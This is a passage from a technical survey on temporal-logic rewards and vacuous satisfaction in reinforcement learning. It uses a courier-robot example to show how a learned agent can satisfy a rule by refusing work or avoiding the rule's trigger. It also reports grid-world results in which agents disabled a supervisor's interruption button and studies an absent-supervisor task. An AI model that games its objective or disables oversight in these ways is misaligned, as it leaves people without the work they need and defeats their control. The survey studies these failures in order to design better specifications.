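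Analysts in process mining, who study organisations' event logs, handle the same problem when they score rules. They call an event that triggers a rule an activation, and they can exclude traces without one from the rule's score. Suppose a courier robot works 100 shifts, accepts a job on ten of them and delivers on six of those ten. It satisfies the response clause on 96% of all shifts but on only 60% of the shifts with an activation. A robot that never accepts a job would score 100% if all shifts counted, but it gets no score if only shifts with an activation count. Counting activations doesn't fix a badly written response clause, because one delivery after ten acceptances still fulfils all ten.

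A sample of recordings also can't prove that a trigger never occurs. If a robot accepts no job in 100 independent episodes, an acceptance rate of up to about 3% per episode is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Unless the recordings include job offers, nobody can tell a robot that refuses work from one that received no offers.

### Searching for traces that trigger the rule

When most recordings are vacuous, engineers can look for non-vacuous ones using falsification, an automated search for inputs that make a system violate its requirement. The search usually relies on a number called robustness, which is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails. Its magnitude grows as the trace gets further from the boundary between the two.

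*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, by Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, gives an example of how vacuity distorts the robustness value. A request occurs when a signal rises above 4, and the system must respond with a grant signal that also rises above 4. The request signal reaches 5, but the grant signal reaches only 1. The grant signal falls 3 short, yet the robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to lower the request signal by 1, so that no request occurs.

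Their remedy is to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and to measure each side separately. Output robustness is the margin at the output for a fixed input, and it is infinite if no output could break the rule. Input vacuity measures how far the input could change before the output began to matter. They applied both to a simulated engine whose air-to-fuel ratio must stay close to a target after the accelerator pedal moves by more than 10 degrees. In one simulation, the pedal moved by 9.95 degrees and ordinary robustness was 0.08, which looks like a narrow pass. The output robustness was infinite, and the input vacuity was 0.05, which is how far the pedal was from triggering the rule.

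The choice of robustness measure can decide whether a search finds a violation. With the pedal angle in degrees, ordinary robustness and output robustness led to the same violation. When the researchers expressed the angle in revolutions, which doesn't change the meaning of the rule, ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts and the search failed. The search using output robustness found a violation after 88 attempts. On an industrial fuel-cell model, neither measure led to a violation.

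*Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem by splitting the search in two. Ferrère and colleagues describe the method as first looking for inputs that make the trigger occur, then for a continuation on which the response fails. A tester of the courier would first look for circumstances in which the robot accepts a job, then for a shift on which the parcel doesn't arrive.

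Separating inputs from outputs would classify an idle courier's shift as non-vacuously true. Accepting a job is one of the robot's outputs, so a different output (accepting a job and failing to deliver) could break the rule, which makes the output robustness finite. The trigger test classifies the same shift as vacuous. Ferrère and colleagues describe their measure as complementary to that test when a trigger depends on outputs.

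### Formulas written by language models

Language models now write many formal requirements from English descriptions, and the checks on their output vary in strength. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses Spot, a software library for temporal logic, to check that a generated formula is neither true of every trace nor false of every trace. This check would catch G(error → (error U error)), but it would accept the courier's φ and the busy-and-grant formula, in which busy contributes nothing.

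*LASA* (2025), a system that generates security properties for chips, gives the language model nine rules about vacuity and prompts it to judge its own properties. According to the prompt, a property is non-vacuous if it does not meet at least one of the nine vacuity conditions. Read literally, this test is lenient, because a property could meet the other eight and still pass. This step also relies on the model's judgement, although a solver could have given a proof.

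Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, ran two generation tools on two hardware designs and checked the resulting assertions against the designs. Of the 905 assertions, 244 (27%) were vacuous, and the rate was between 22% and 34% for each combination of tool and design. Mali and Karfa trace this to signal names that the language model made up or took from the English specification, and that don't exist in the design. A trigger that refers to such a signal may never occur, in which case the assertion passes vacuously. The standard coverage score, which should indicate how much of a design the assertions test, was still between 70% and 86%, and Mali and Karfa attribute these high scores mainly to the vacuous assertions. A learned agent's labelling function could cause the same failure if a formula refers to an event that no detector reports.

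In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) test assertions by deliberately inserting faults into the design. If a faulty design still passes, the language model receives that fault as feedback and strengthens the assertions. This also catches assertions that are too weak without being vacuous. For six of seven designs, the final assertions caught between 90% and 100% of the valid faults. For the seventh, a memory controller, they caught 36.8%, partly because some faults changed only timing and had no visible effect within the number of steps the tool examined.

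The method needs a design to alter, but a tester can apply the same idea to a learned agent by running a deliberately bad policy. For the courier robot, that policy could be to never leave the dock, and every shift would still satisfy φ.

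## Why maximising satisfaction probability does not favour the intended behaviour

A courier that never leaves its dock satisfies φ on every shift. So does a courier that accepts every job and delivers it, provided it can do so without collisions. Both get the highest possible score under the usual training objective, so the objective does not favour the working courier. Which behaviour the robot learns depends on other features of the training, such as how the engineer discounts rewards and which actions the robot happens to try first.

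### Ties among satisfying policies

Maximising the sparse acceptance reward means maximising P_sat. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that this also holds when several agents learn at once. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) and *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL instructions, also set maximising P_sat as the goal, for infinite traces.

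Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, call the policies that reach the maximum "probability-optimal". If the courier can always deliver on time without a collision, all of these policies have P_sat = 1 and belong to that set:

- park in the dock for the whole shift;
- accept one job a month and deliver it;
- accept every job and deliver it;
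- toss a coin each morning to decide whether to work.

The calculation does not include the number of deliveries. Parking and working can also tie at a satisfaction probability below 1. If a trolley driver hits the robot on 5% of shifts wherever it is, no policy can exceed 0.95, and parking and working can both reach that value. If working is riskier than parking, parking scores strictly higher, as the next section explains.

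### Shaping the reward does not break the tie

Agents learn slowly from a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the engineer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to each state and time step, and the agent receives the change in Φ at every step. Bacchiani proves that one such scheme, in which the potential reflects how close the agent is to acceptance, has the same optimal policies as the sparse acceptance reward.

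The proof adds up the rewards in an undiscounted episode of H steps:

1. The shaping rewards are Φ₁ − Φ₀, then Φ₂ − Φ₁, and so on up to Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}. Every intermediate term cancels, which leaves Φ_H − Φ₀.
2. Φ₀ depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Its average is some constant m.
3. In this scheme Φ_H has one value, a, if the trace satisfies the formula and a lower value, b, if it doesn't. Its average is therefore a·P_sat + b·(1 − P_sat).
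4. The acceptance reward r adds r·P_sat.

The expected total is

J = (b − m) + (r + a − b)·P_sat

The first bracket is a constant and the second is positive, so J rises and falls with P_sat alone.

For the courier, let Φ be 0 when no delivery is pending and −1 when the robot is carrying a parcel or has collided, and let r be 1. Accepting a job then lowers the total reward by 1, and delivering the parcel raises it by 1. A working shift and a parked shift both end with a total of 1, while a failed shift ends with −1, so J = 2·P_sat − 1. Shaping can still change which optimal policy the robot learns, because a robot that hasn't yet learned to deliver receives a penalty as soon as it accepts a job.

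Bacchiani limits the result to potentials of this kind. Other rewards can distinguish between satisfying traces, though not necessarily in a useful way. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward based on robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies a task. Its potentials also cancel, apart from a constant, but the remaining score U increases with the margin and is at most 0 on a trace that violates the task. If U* is the highest attainable score, a policy's satisfaction probability is at least its average U divided by U*.

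This guarantee can be loose. Suppose U* is 10. A policy that scores 10 on 80% of its traces and fails with a score of 0 on the rest averages 8, while a policy that never fails but scores 1 on every trace averages only 1. The robustness reward breaks the tie between two policies that always succeed, but it can rank an unreliable policy above a reliable one.

### Stronger and weaker formulas

Bacchiani's second result concerns two formulas, φ_strong and φ_weak, where every trace that satisfies φ_strong also satisfies φ_weak. A policy that satisfies φ_strong with probability 1 is optimal for both formulas, under both the sparse acceptance reward and the shaped reward.

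The policy's traces satisfy φ_strong with probability 1, so they also satisfy φ_weak with probability 1. No policy can have a satisfaction probability above 1, so this policy maximises the sparse reward for each formula. The shaped reward has the same optimal policies, so the policy maximises that as well.

Two strengthenings of the courier's formula show what follows:

- φ ∧ F deliver, which requires at least one delivery;
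- φ ∧ G ¬accept, which forbids the robot from accepting anything.

If the robot can deliver only what it has accepted, no trace satisfies both formulas. Each formula implies φ, so a policy that satisfies either with probability 1 is optimal for φ. Training on φ alone therefore can't distinguish the working courier from the parked one. Training on φ ∧ F deliver can at least rule out the parked courier, which satisfies that formula with probability 0.

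When some policy surely satisfies the stronger formula, every optimal policy for that formula is also optimal for the weaker one, but the weaker formula usually has other optimal policies too. If the best possible courier completes a delivery on only 90% of shifts, the theorem doesn't apply to F deliver. In that case, if parking satisfies φ every time, the courier is not optimal for φ.

Bacchiani uses the theorem to criticise a natural way of testing whether a clause influenced training, which is to weaken the clause, train again and compare the two policies. If one policy is perfect for both objectives, any difference between the learned policies may reflect only how each run happened to break ties between optimal policies. A sounder comparison uses two objectives that no single policy can satisfy perfectly, such as one that requires the agent to visit a square and one that forbids visiting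 it.

### Discounting and step costs

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step before it arrives. This breaks many ties, usually in favour of whatever takes less time.

Take a separate errand for the courier. A nurse wants it to collect blood samples from a ward and bring them to the laboratory, but the engineer writes only ¬collision U lab ("reach the laboratory without a collision on the way"). Going straight to the laboratory takes 5 steps, and going by way of the ward takes 30. Both routes are safe, so both have P_sat = 1. Now let γ be 0.99 and let the robot receive a reward of 1 when it first satisfies the formula:

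- the direct route is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951;
- the intended route is worth 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.740.

The robot that arrives empty-handed has the higher value. Raising γ to 0.999 shrinks the gap (0.995 against 0.970) but doesn't close it. Discounting can also outweigh a difference in reliability. The direct route would still have the higher value if it failed on one run in five, because 0.8 × 0.951 is about 0.761.

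Whether discounting breaks ties between policies depends on when the episode ends. Adalat and colleagues show that discounting gives earlier satisfaction a higher return when an episode may stop early. If every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, γ^H, and all ties remain.

A penalty per step has a similar effect to discounting. With no discount and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the direct route has a return of 0.95 and the intended route 0.70, if the penalties stop on arrival. Engineers add such penalties to discourage unnecessary steps, but the penalties apply equally to the steps that the nurse wanted.

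### Three treatments of time

For formulas over infinite traces, the usual reward is 1 at each visit to an accepting state of the automaton. Researchers disagree about how to discount these visits, and the choice determines which policies with equal satisfaction probability also have equal expected return.

Jackermeier and Abate discount every step in DeepLTL because they want efficient policies, and they accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest possible satisfaction probability. An example in their paper, adapted from earlier work, shows this trade-off. Action a leads to a loop that visits an accepting state on every second step. Action b leads, with probability 0.99, to a loop that visits one on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Action a always satisfies the formula, but at γ = 0.99 its return is 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50, while b's is 0.99/(1 − γ) = 99.

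The example comes from Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, who call such behaviour "catastrophic" and propose a remedy. Under eventual discounting, the discount factor applies only on steps when the automaton is in an accepting state. The time between visits costs nothing. A trace that satisfies the formula visits accepting states infinitely often, so it is worth

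1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

however long the gaps are. Every policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 therefore has the same return. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, pursue the same aim with a discount that varies by state and a counter of accepting visits.

Eventual discounting does distinguish between some policies that fail equally often, because it gives a higher score to the one that fails after more visits to accepting states. A trace that makes n such visits before failing has value (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a trace that fails after 100 visits still gets 63% of the value of success. Voloshin and colleagues bound the satisfaction probability lost by maximising this value. The bound shrinks as γ approaches 1, as long as the average number of visits in failing traces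 is bounded.

Littman and colleagues change the logic instead. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a small chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually p" fails if it expires before p occurs, while "always p" succeeds if it expires before p is violated. They did this to improve learnability. Under ordinary LTL, "always stay here" has a satisfaction probability of 1 in a state that the agent can occupy for ever and 0 in a state that it leaves after a million steps on average. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish such states reliably. With expiring operators, a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a limited error in the result.

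The table below shows how each treatment scores the errand and φ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. For φ, it compares a parked courier with one that accepts a single job at the start, delivers it 30 steps later and then parks. The discount factor is 0.99. In geometric LTL, "eventually" and "until" have a 1% chance of expiring at each step, and "always" lasts long enough to cover the delivery.

| Objective | Errand: direct / by way of the ward | φ: parked / one delivery |
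|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Discounting every step | 0.951 / 0.740 | 1 / 0.740 |
| Eventual discounting | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Geometric LTL | 0.951 / 0.740 | 1 / 0.740 |

Discounting at every step penalises delivery because the automaton is not in its accepting state while a parcel is pending, so the courier misses the 30 rewards with the highest weight. In geometric LTL, the obligation to deliver may expire while the courier is still on its way, which counts as a violation. A parked robot avoids this risk because it has no obligation that could expire.

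Averaging the reward over an endless run, with no discount, restores the tie for φ, since 30 missed rewards don't change the average. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes a finer criterion, bias optimality, which separates policies with equal averages by the reward they collect before settling into their long-run behaviour. For the courier, this criterion would again rank parking first, by those 30 rewards.

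Some ties remain under discounting too. Bacchiani's running example uses FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. An added clause, G(act → F reset), requires an agent that visits the square act to visit the square reset later. One path visits both squares and another avoids act, but both reach the goal in eight moves. With a reward on reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, both are worth about 0.923, although only the first triggers the requirement to visit reset. Geometric LTL would rank the path that avoids act higher, because the requirement might expire before the agent gets there.

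### Ties that the learning algorithm breaks

When several policies tie on the objective, the algorithm still has to return one of them. In Q-learning, the standard method that Bacchiani uses, the agent keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. After each attempt, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the observed result. The agent mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.

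The initial value estimates can determine which action the robot prefers. Suppose accepting and declining a job both have a true value of 1, and each attempt closes 40% of the gap between the estimate and the true value, which is Bacchiani's setting. If both estimates start at 0, five attempts at declining raise its estimate to 0.92, while two attempts at accepting raise its estimate to 0.64. The robot therefore prefers to decline, which it has already done more often, and the preference reinforces itself. If both estimates start at 2, the same attempts leave declining at 1.08 and accepting at 1.36, so the robot prefers the action it has tried less. With enough further training both estimates reach 1, and the choice may then depend on rounding or on which action the program lists first.

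Exploration also favours short routes. A robot that picks at random among four moves follows a particular 5-step route about once in 1,000 attempts and a particular 30-step route about once in 10¹⁸. Even after the robot has found both routes, basic Q-learning passes the reward back only one step per successful run. If all estimates start at 0, the first move of the 5-step route gains value on the fifth success, and the first move of the 30-step route only on the thirtieth. By then the robot may have settled on the 5-step route, even without discounting.

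Many algorithms also reward randomness in the choice of actions, measured as entropy, to keep the agent exploring. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this bonus makes the optimal policy unique. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as the bonus shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the policy with the highest weighted entropy among those that are optimal without the bonus. In the method of *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limiting policy chooses each of the best actions in a state with equal probability. A courier for which accepting and declining were both optimal would then accept half of its offers.

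Training can favour high-entropy optimal policies even without an entropy bonus. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) shows that a simple algorithm with no entropy bonus and no deliberate exploration still tends towards such policies. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that an idealised, continuous-time version of another common method, the natural policy gradient, converges to the optimal policy with the highest generalised entropy, which is measured relative to a reference policy.

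A reference policy's weaknesses can affect the policy trained from it. Suppose a robot works in a predictable building, with undiscounted episodes, one job offer per shift and a small penalty for departing from the reference policy. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the trained policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its satisfying traces. If the reference robot accepts half of its offers but delivers only one accepted parcel in five, then 10% of its shifts satisfy φ with a delivery and 50% satisfy φ because it declined. After training, P_sat is 1 and the robot delivers every parcel it accepts, but it accepts only one offer in six because the reference robot failed most of its deliveries.

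### Whether the indifference is harmless

For many ties, it doesn't matter which behaviour the robot chooses. Few people care whether the courier passes a table on the left or the right, and a formula that leaves this open gives the robot useful freedom. A designer might argue that no tie matters, because the formula defines which traces are acceptable, the robot produces only acceptable ones, and anyone who wanted deliveries should have specified them.

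A trace can be acceptable even when a policy that produces it is not. A robot can stay in the dock for a whole shift if there are no jobs, but a robot that does so every day, even when there are jobs, is useless. P_sat averages over individual traces, counting whether each one satisfies the specification, so it can't express the requirement that at least some shifts include a delivery.

Training also breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the formula, in ways the designer never chose. On the laboratory errand, discounting, step costs, random exploration and the slow spread of rewards all favour the robot that arrives without the samples, even if the designer is indifferent between the two behaviours. Training can instead favour delivery, for instance if it starts from a reference policy that already delivers reliably, but the good behaviour then comes from the reference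 policy rather than the formula.

Shah and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward among those that maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The formula defines what counts as achieving the task, and the reward defines the best way of achieving it. This helps only if the reward measures the work that the formula fails to require. A reward for low energy consumption, one of their examples, would favour the courier that stays in its dock, whereas a reward for each completed delivery would favour the one that works.

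## Avoiding the trigger of a conditional requirement

If working adds any risk of violating φ, a courier that refuses work and stays parked is more likely to satisfy φ than one that works; otherwise, the two are equally likely to satisfy it.

Suppose the robot hits something on 5% of its jobs and never hits anything when it has no job. A single collision violates φ for the whole shift. If collisions on different jobs are independent, a robot that accepts n jobs satisfies φ with probability 0.95ⁿ.

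| Jobs accepted | P_sat | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 9.5 |

(The last column assumes that the robot continues to its next job after a collision.) Refusing every job is now strictly best, and making the robot more reliable doesn't change that. A robot that succeeds on 99.9% of its jobs satisfies φ on 99% of ten-job shifts, while one that refuses every job satisfies it on 100%.

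If the robot loses parcels instead of hitting things, the numbers change but refusal still ranks first. One delivery can fulfil several obligations, so a robot that takes ten jobs one after another satisfies φ exactly when the last delivery succeeds. Its P_sat is therefore 0.95.

The pressure to refuse is strongest early in training. Let the robot receive one offer per shift, accept it with probability q and complete an accepted job with probability s. Then

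P_sat = 1 − q(1 − s)

Raising q lowers P_sat at a rate of 1 − s. This rate is 0.8 for an untrained robot that completes 20% of its jobs, which is 16 times the rate for a robot that completes 95%. Raising s increases P_sat at a rate of q, so as the robot learns to refuse jobs, it gains less from getting better at deliveries. It also makes fewer attempts to learn from, and could settle on refusing everything before it learns to deliver reliably.

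### Adding a payment for deliveries

An engineer might respond by paying the robot r for each delivery, on top of a reward of λ for satisfying φ. A robot that refuses everything receives λ. A robot that accepts one job expects 0.95r + 0.95λ, so accepting pays only if

0.95r > 0.05λ

or r > λ/19, about 0.053λ. For a general success rate s, the condition is s > λ/(λ + r). If the engineer sets λ to 100r because safety matters most, the robot should refuse every job until it succeeds on more than 99% of them.

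With several jobs, the result depends on whether a collision ends the shift. If it does, the threshold of 0.053λ applies to each job in turn. If the robot carries on, it loses λ at the first collision and nothing more for later collisions that day. Ten jobs are then worth 9.5r + 0.599λ, which exceeds λ when r is above about 0.042λ. For payments between 0.042λ and 0.053λ, the robot should refuse a single job but accept a batch of ten, and it would violate φ on 40% of those shifts.

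A large enough reward thus makes the robot work, but also makes it tolerate collisions. The engineer has to decide how many deliveries justify one collision, which φ was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Robustness of an implication as a reward

Some researchers use the robustness ρ of a signal temporal logic (STL) formula as the reward. For a condition such as "speed exceeds 50", ρ is the speed minus 50. Negation flips the sign, and "always" takes the lowest value over time. Li, Vasile and Belta, in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, score an implication in the standard way:

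ρ(trigger → response) = max(−ρ(trigger), ρ(response))

The agent can therefore score well either by responding well or by staying far from the trigger. Take the rule "if speed exceeds 50 km/h, keep a distance of more than 30 m". Its score at any moment is

max(50 − speed, distance − 30)

A car driving at 20 km/h, 10 m behind the car ahead, scores 30. A car driving at 60 km/h with a gap of 40 m scores only 10, although it is required to keep its distance and does, while the slow car is not. The fast car would need a gap of 60 m to match the slow car's score. Since "always" takes the lowest score over the trip, one minute at 60 km/h with a 40 m gap limits the score for the whole trip to at most 10.

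The slow car also gets no reward for improving its response, because its score stays at 30 whether the gap is 10 m or 60 m. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, discuss the equivalent problem for "and", where improving one part doesn't change the overall score unless that part has the lowest score. They propose a smoother score to which every part contributes. A smoother score could also reward the slow car for widening its gap, but the car would still have an incentive to avoid the trigger as long as slowing down also raises the score.

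The choice of units can decide which car scores higher:

| Units | 20 km/h, 10 m gap | 60 km/h, 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| km/h and metres | 30 | 10 |
| metres per second and metres | 8.3 | 10 |
| km/h and feet | 30 | 33 |

The rule means the same in every row, but the slow car scores higher only in the first. No choice of units fully removes the incentive to slow down, because at any given gap, slowing down never lowers the score.

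*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem. One of its examples requires a car's speed to exceed 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). An engine at 2,000 rpm scores 2,000, while an engine at 4,500 rpm in a car travelling at 80 scores only 60. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance 60 times worse. The paper is about searching for violations, but an agent trained on the same score would have a strong incentive to keep the engine slow.

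In one experiment, Li and colleagues rescale the conditions so that all of them count equally. Rescaling helps, but someone still has to choose the scale. If the engineer divides each margin in the driving rule by its threshold, the slow car again scores higher than the fast one, 0.6 to 0.33.

Output robustness would make a worse reward than ordinary robustness, because it is infinite whenever the trigger never occurs. In an example from *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a request signal stays 1 below the level that counts as a request, and the ordinary robustness is only 1. An agent that controlled this signal could earn an infinite reward by never making a request.

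### Who controls the trigger

All of this assumes that the agent can influence whether the trigger occurs. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) lists fifteen driving rules, which differ in how much influence the car has:

| Trigger | Required response | Who controls the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Parking brake is on | Stop | The car |
| Rain | Turn on the wipers | The environment |
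| Ice or strong wind | Reduce speed | The environment |
| Short following distance | Reduce speed | Both, through the car's speed and the traffic |
| Construction zone | Reduce speed until the zone ends | Both, through the car's route |

Some triggers depend on both the agent and its environment. One rule requires a lane change if the car plans to pass, the left side is clear and there is a lane to the left. Traffic determines whether the left side is clear, but a car that never plans to pass never has to change lanes under this rule.

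If the environment controls the trigger, the agent has to learn the response. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) trains a driving policy on sampled scenarios that determine whether an intersection has a stop sign or a traffic light and whether the car is told to yield. The policy is also given its route, so it can't choose a road without traffic lights. Bacchiani tests a similar case in a small grid world called Absent Supervisor, where the agent can't control whether its supervisor is present and must avoid a punishable action even when the supervisor is away. Training on the sparse acceptance reward reached a satisfaction probability of only 0.5 in all 50 runs, while the shaped reward reached 1. The failures lowered the satisfaction probability, whereas an agent that could have kept the supervisor present might have scored 1 without learning the rule.

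Shared control is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital stops letting the courier refuse jobs. The dispatch system now assigns them automatically, but only to robots within radio range. A robot that waits near the wards gets a job on 80% of shifts, and one that waits in the basement gets a job on 10%. With at most one job per shift and the same 5% risk, P_sat is 0.96 near the wards and 0.995 in the basement. The robot never refuses anything, but the objective still favours the place where it gets the least work. Giving the environment control of the trigger solves the problem only if the agent can't change how often the trigger occurs by moving elsewhere. (In reactive synthesis, a system can similarly satisfy a conditional specification by making its environment break an assumption.)

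The other clauses of a specification can also make a trigger unavoidable. Li and colleagues trained a robot arm to put bread in a toaster. One clause requires the gripper to stay open from the step after it reaches the slot. A robot whose gripper never reached the slot would satisfy that clause, but another clause requires the gripper to reach the slot eventually. A third requires the gripper to stay closed until it reaches the slot, and this clause also fails if the gripper never gets there.

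The physics of Bacchiani's water tank similarly prevents the controller from avoiding the trigger. Whenever the controller switches between open and closed, it must stay in the new mode for a minimum time. It could avoid this obligation by never switching, but the tank's dynamics would then take the water level outside its required bounds. The vacuity score V was 0 for both switching clauses, so they mattered on every successful trace.

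### Wanted and unwanted avoidance

Designers often want a system to avoid the trigger. Suppose the hospital adds the rule G(fire → F alarm), which requires the courier to raise the alarm if it starts a fire. The ideal courier never starts a fire, so it satisfies the rule vacuously.

Replacing accept with fire and deliver with alarm turns the delivery rule, G(accept → F deliver), into the alarm rule. The same replacement turns a shift with no jobs into a shift with no fires, without changing the formula's truth or its satisfaction probability. A vacuity check that uses only the formula and the trace must also give the same result for both. The two cases differ in what the words mean to the hospital, so someone has to supply that information separately.

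A designer who wants the agent to avoid something can prohibit it outright. Bacchiani does this in Safe Interruptibility, a grid world where pressing a button disables the mechanism that a supervisor would use to stop the agent. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal and never press the button. Agents trained on the task reward alone pressed it in 47 of 50 runs, while agents trained on the formula never did. The latter reached the goal only half the time, the best possible rate without pressing the button. The task reward conflicted with the formula, which correctly expressed the designer's wish.

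Whether avoidance is desirable can also depend on the circumstances. A car that never exceeds 50 km/h avoids the distance rule, which is sensible in a town but obstructive on a motorway. Similarly, a courier should probably refuse a parcel that it is likely to drop. Suppose it completes 99% of jobs with light parcels but only 60% of those with heavy ones. Maximising P_sat leads it to refuse both. If the payment is a tenth of λ, it should accept any job with a success rate above 91%, so it takes the light parcels and refuses the heavy ones. Setting the payment therefore requires a judgement about which refusals are reasonable, and φ does not contain that judgement.

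### Documented cases

Very few published experiments show a learned policy avoiding the trigger of a temporal logic rule. The clearest examples are two tasks in Bacchiani's study. Every policy learned in Taxi avoided a maintenance condition, and some policies in FrozenLake skipped the square that creates an obligation. Neither result tests the strict preference in the courier calculation, because Taxi policies trained without any reward from the formula also avoided the condition, and the two routes in FrozenLake were equally good. Both tasks are small grid worlds, and Bacchiani acknowledges that this limits what they can show about deep RL or continuous control.

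The best example from automated driving is a planner that doesn't learn. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that repairs planned trajectories that would break a traffic rule. The program rewrites each rule as a list of alternatives, any of which would satisfy it. For a conditional rule, the list includes both the response and ways to avoid the trigger. A solver tries the alternatives in order, starting with those that seem easiest to change.

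One rule forbids a car from passing the stop line at a stop sign until it has stopped there for three seconds. The solver's first option concerned the car's past, which no manoeuvre could change. The second, which scored −0.968, was to keep the stop line in front of the car, so that the car never passed it. The required three-second stop came next at −0.970. In the repaired trajectory, the car braked and stopped before the line.

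Another rule requires a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The solver first chose not being in the same lane (score −0.236) over keeping the safe distance (score −0.351). The choice of units cannot explain this preference, because Lin and colleagues put all scores on the same scale by deriving each one from the share of simulated futures in which a condition holds.

Avoiding the trigger was reasonable in both cases. A careful driver would stop at the line, and the program plans only a few seconds ahead, so the car can still cross later. Lin and colleagues regard satisfying only part of a rule as natural and often acceptable in practice, although their example is of satisfying the response, not avoiding the trigger. A courier that avoided its trigger for a few seconds would also do little harm, but a policy that avoided it on every shift would be harmful.

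Many experiments give a learner no trigger to avoid, so the small number of cases doesn't show that the problem is rare. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) tests five tasks, including parking and cruise control, and none of its formulas is conditional. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) presents a method for complex STL tasks but excludes "or", and therefore implications, as well as formulas that nest "eventually" inside "always". Either restriction rules out G(accept → F deliver). By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that most industrial specifications consist of a trigger and a countermeasure.

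## Staying inactive so that safety clauses hold

A courier that refuses every job never triggers the response clause of φ. The other half, G ¬collision, has no trigger, but the courier can satisfy it just as easily by parking where nothing can hit it. An agent can satisfy any specification made only of safety clauses in the same way, as long as it has a safe place to stay.

### Safety and liveness

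*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violating trace has a beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the specification. For example, once the courier has hit a trolley, nothing it does later can make G ¬collision true. The definition also covers rules that depend on past events, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds after it opens.

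A liveness property is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. F deliver is an example, since a robot that has delivered nothing so far could still deliver later. G ¬collision is violated only if a collision happens, so a robot that stays parked forever can satisfy it. That robot violates F deliver, so requiring both formulas rules it out.

Not every liveness clause excludes inactivity. Over infinite traces, G(accept → F deliver) is also a liveness property, because one later delivery can satisfy the requirement for every earlier acceptance. The parked courier still satisfies it, because it never accepts anything. To find out whether a clause excludes inactivity, an engineer has to check it against the trace on which nothing happens.

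A vacuity check doesn't flag a robot that satisfies G ¬collision by parking, because no trace satisfies the strengthened formula. Bacchiani's score V is therefore 0 for every policy that ever succeeds. A score of 0 would normally mean that the clause mattered, but here a parked robot gets the same score as one that steers around people all day. Bacchiani treats such parts of a formula as sanity checks rather than ordinary evidence.

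The check's result depends on how the engineer writes the rule. G(near → slow) requires the robot to move slowly whenever it is near a person. A robot parked in an empty room is never near anyone, so the rule would still hold if slow were replaced by false, and V for slow is 1. The check flags this rule but not the earlier one, although the robot is equally idle under both.

### A safe place to stay

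*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that currently meet the constraints from states in which a given policy will keep meeting them. A place is safe to stay in only if the policy of doing nothing will keep meeting the constraints there. The courier's dock qualifies, but a spot in a busy corridor may not, even if it is safe now.

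In some systems, an agent can't stay safe by remaining inactive. The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, must neither overflow nor run dry, so its controller has to keep operating the valve. In a simulated walking task from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot can't prevent a violation set up by its previous step once it is airborne, so it has to plan before it leaves the ground.

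### A limit on risk

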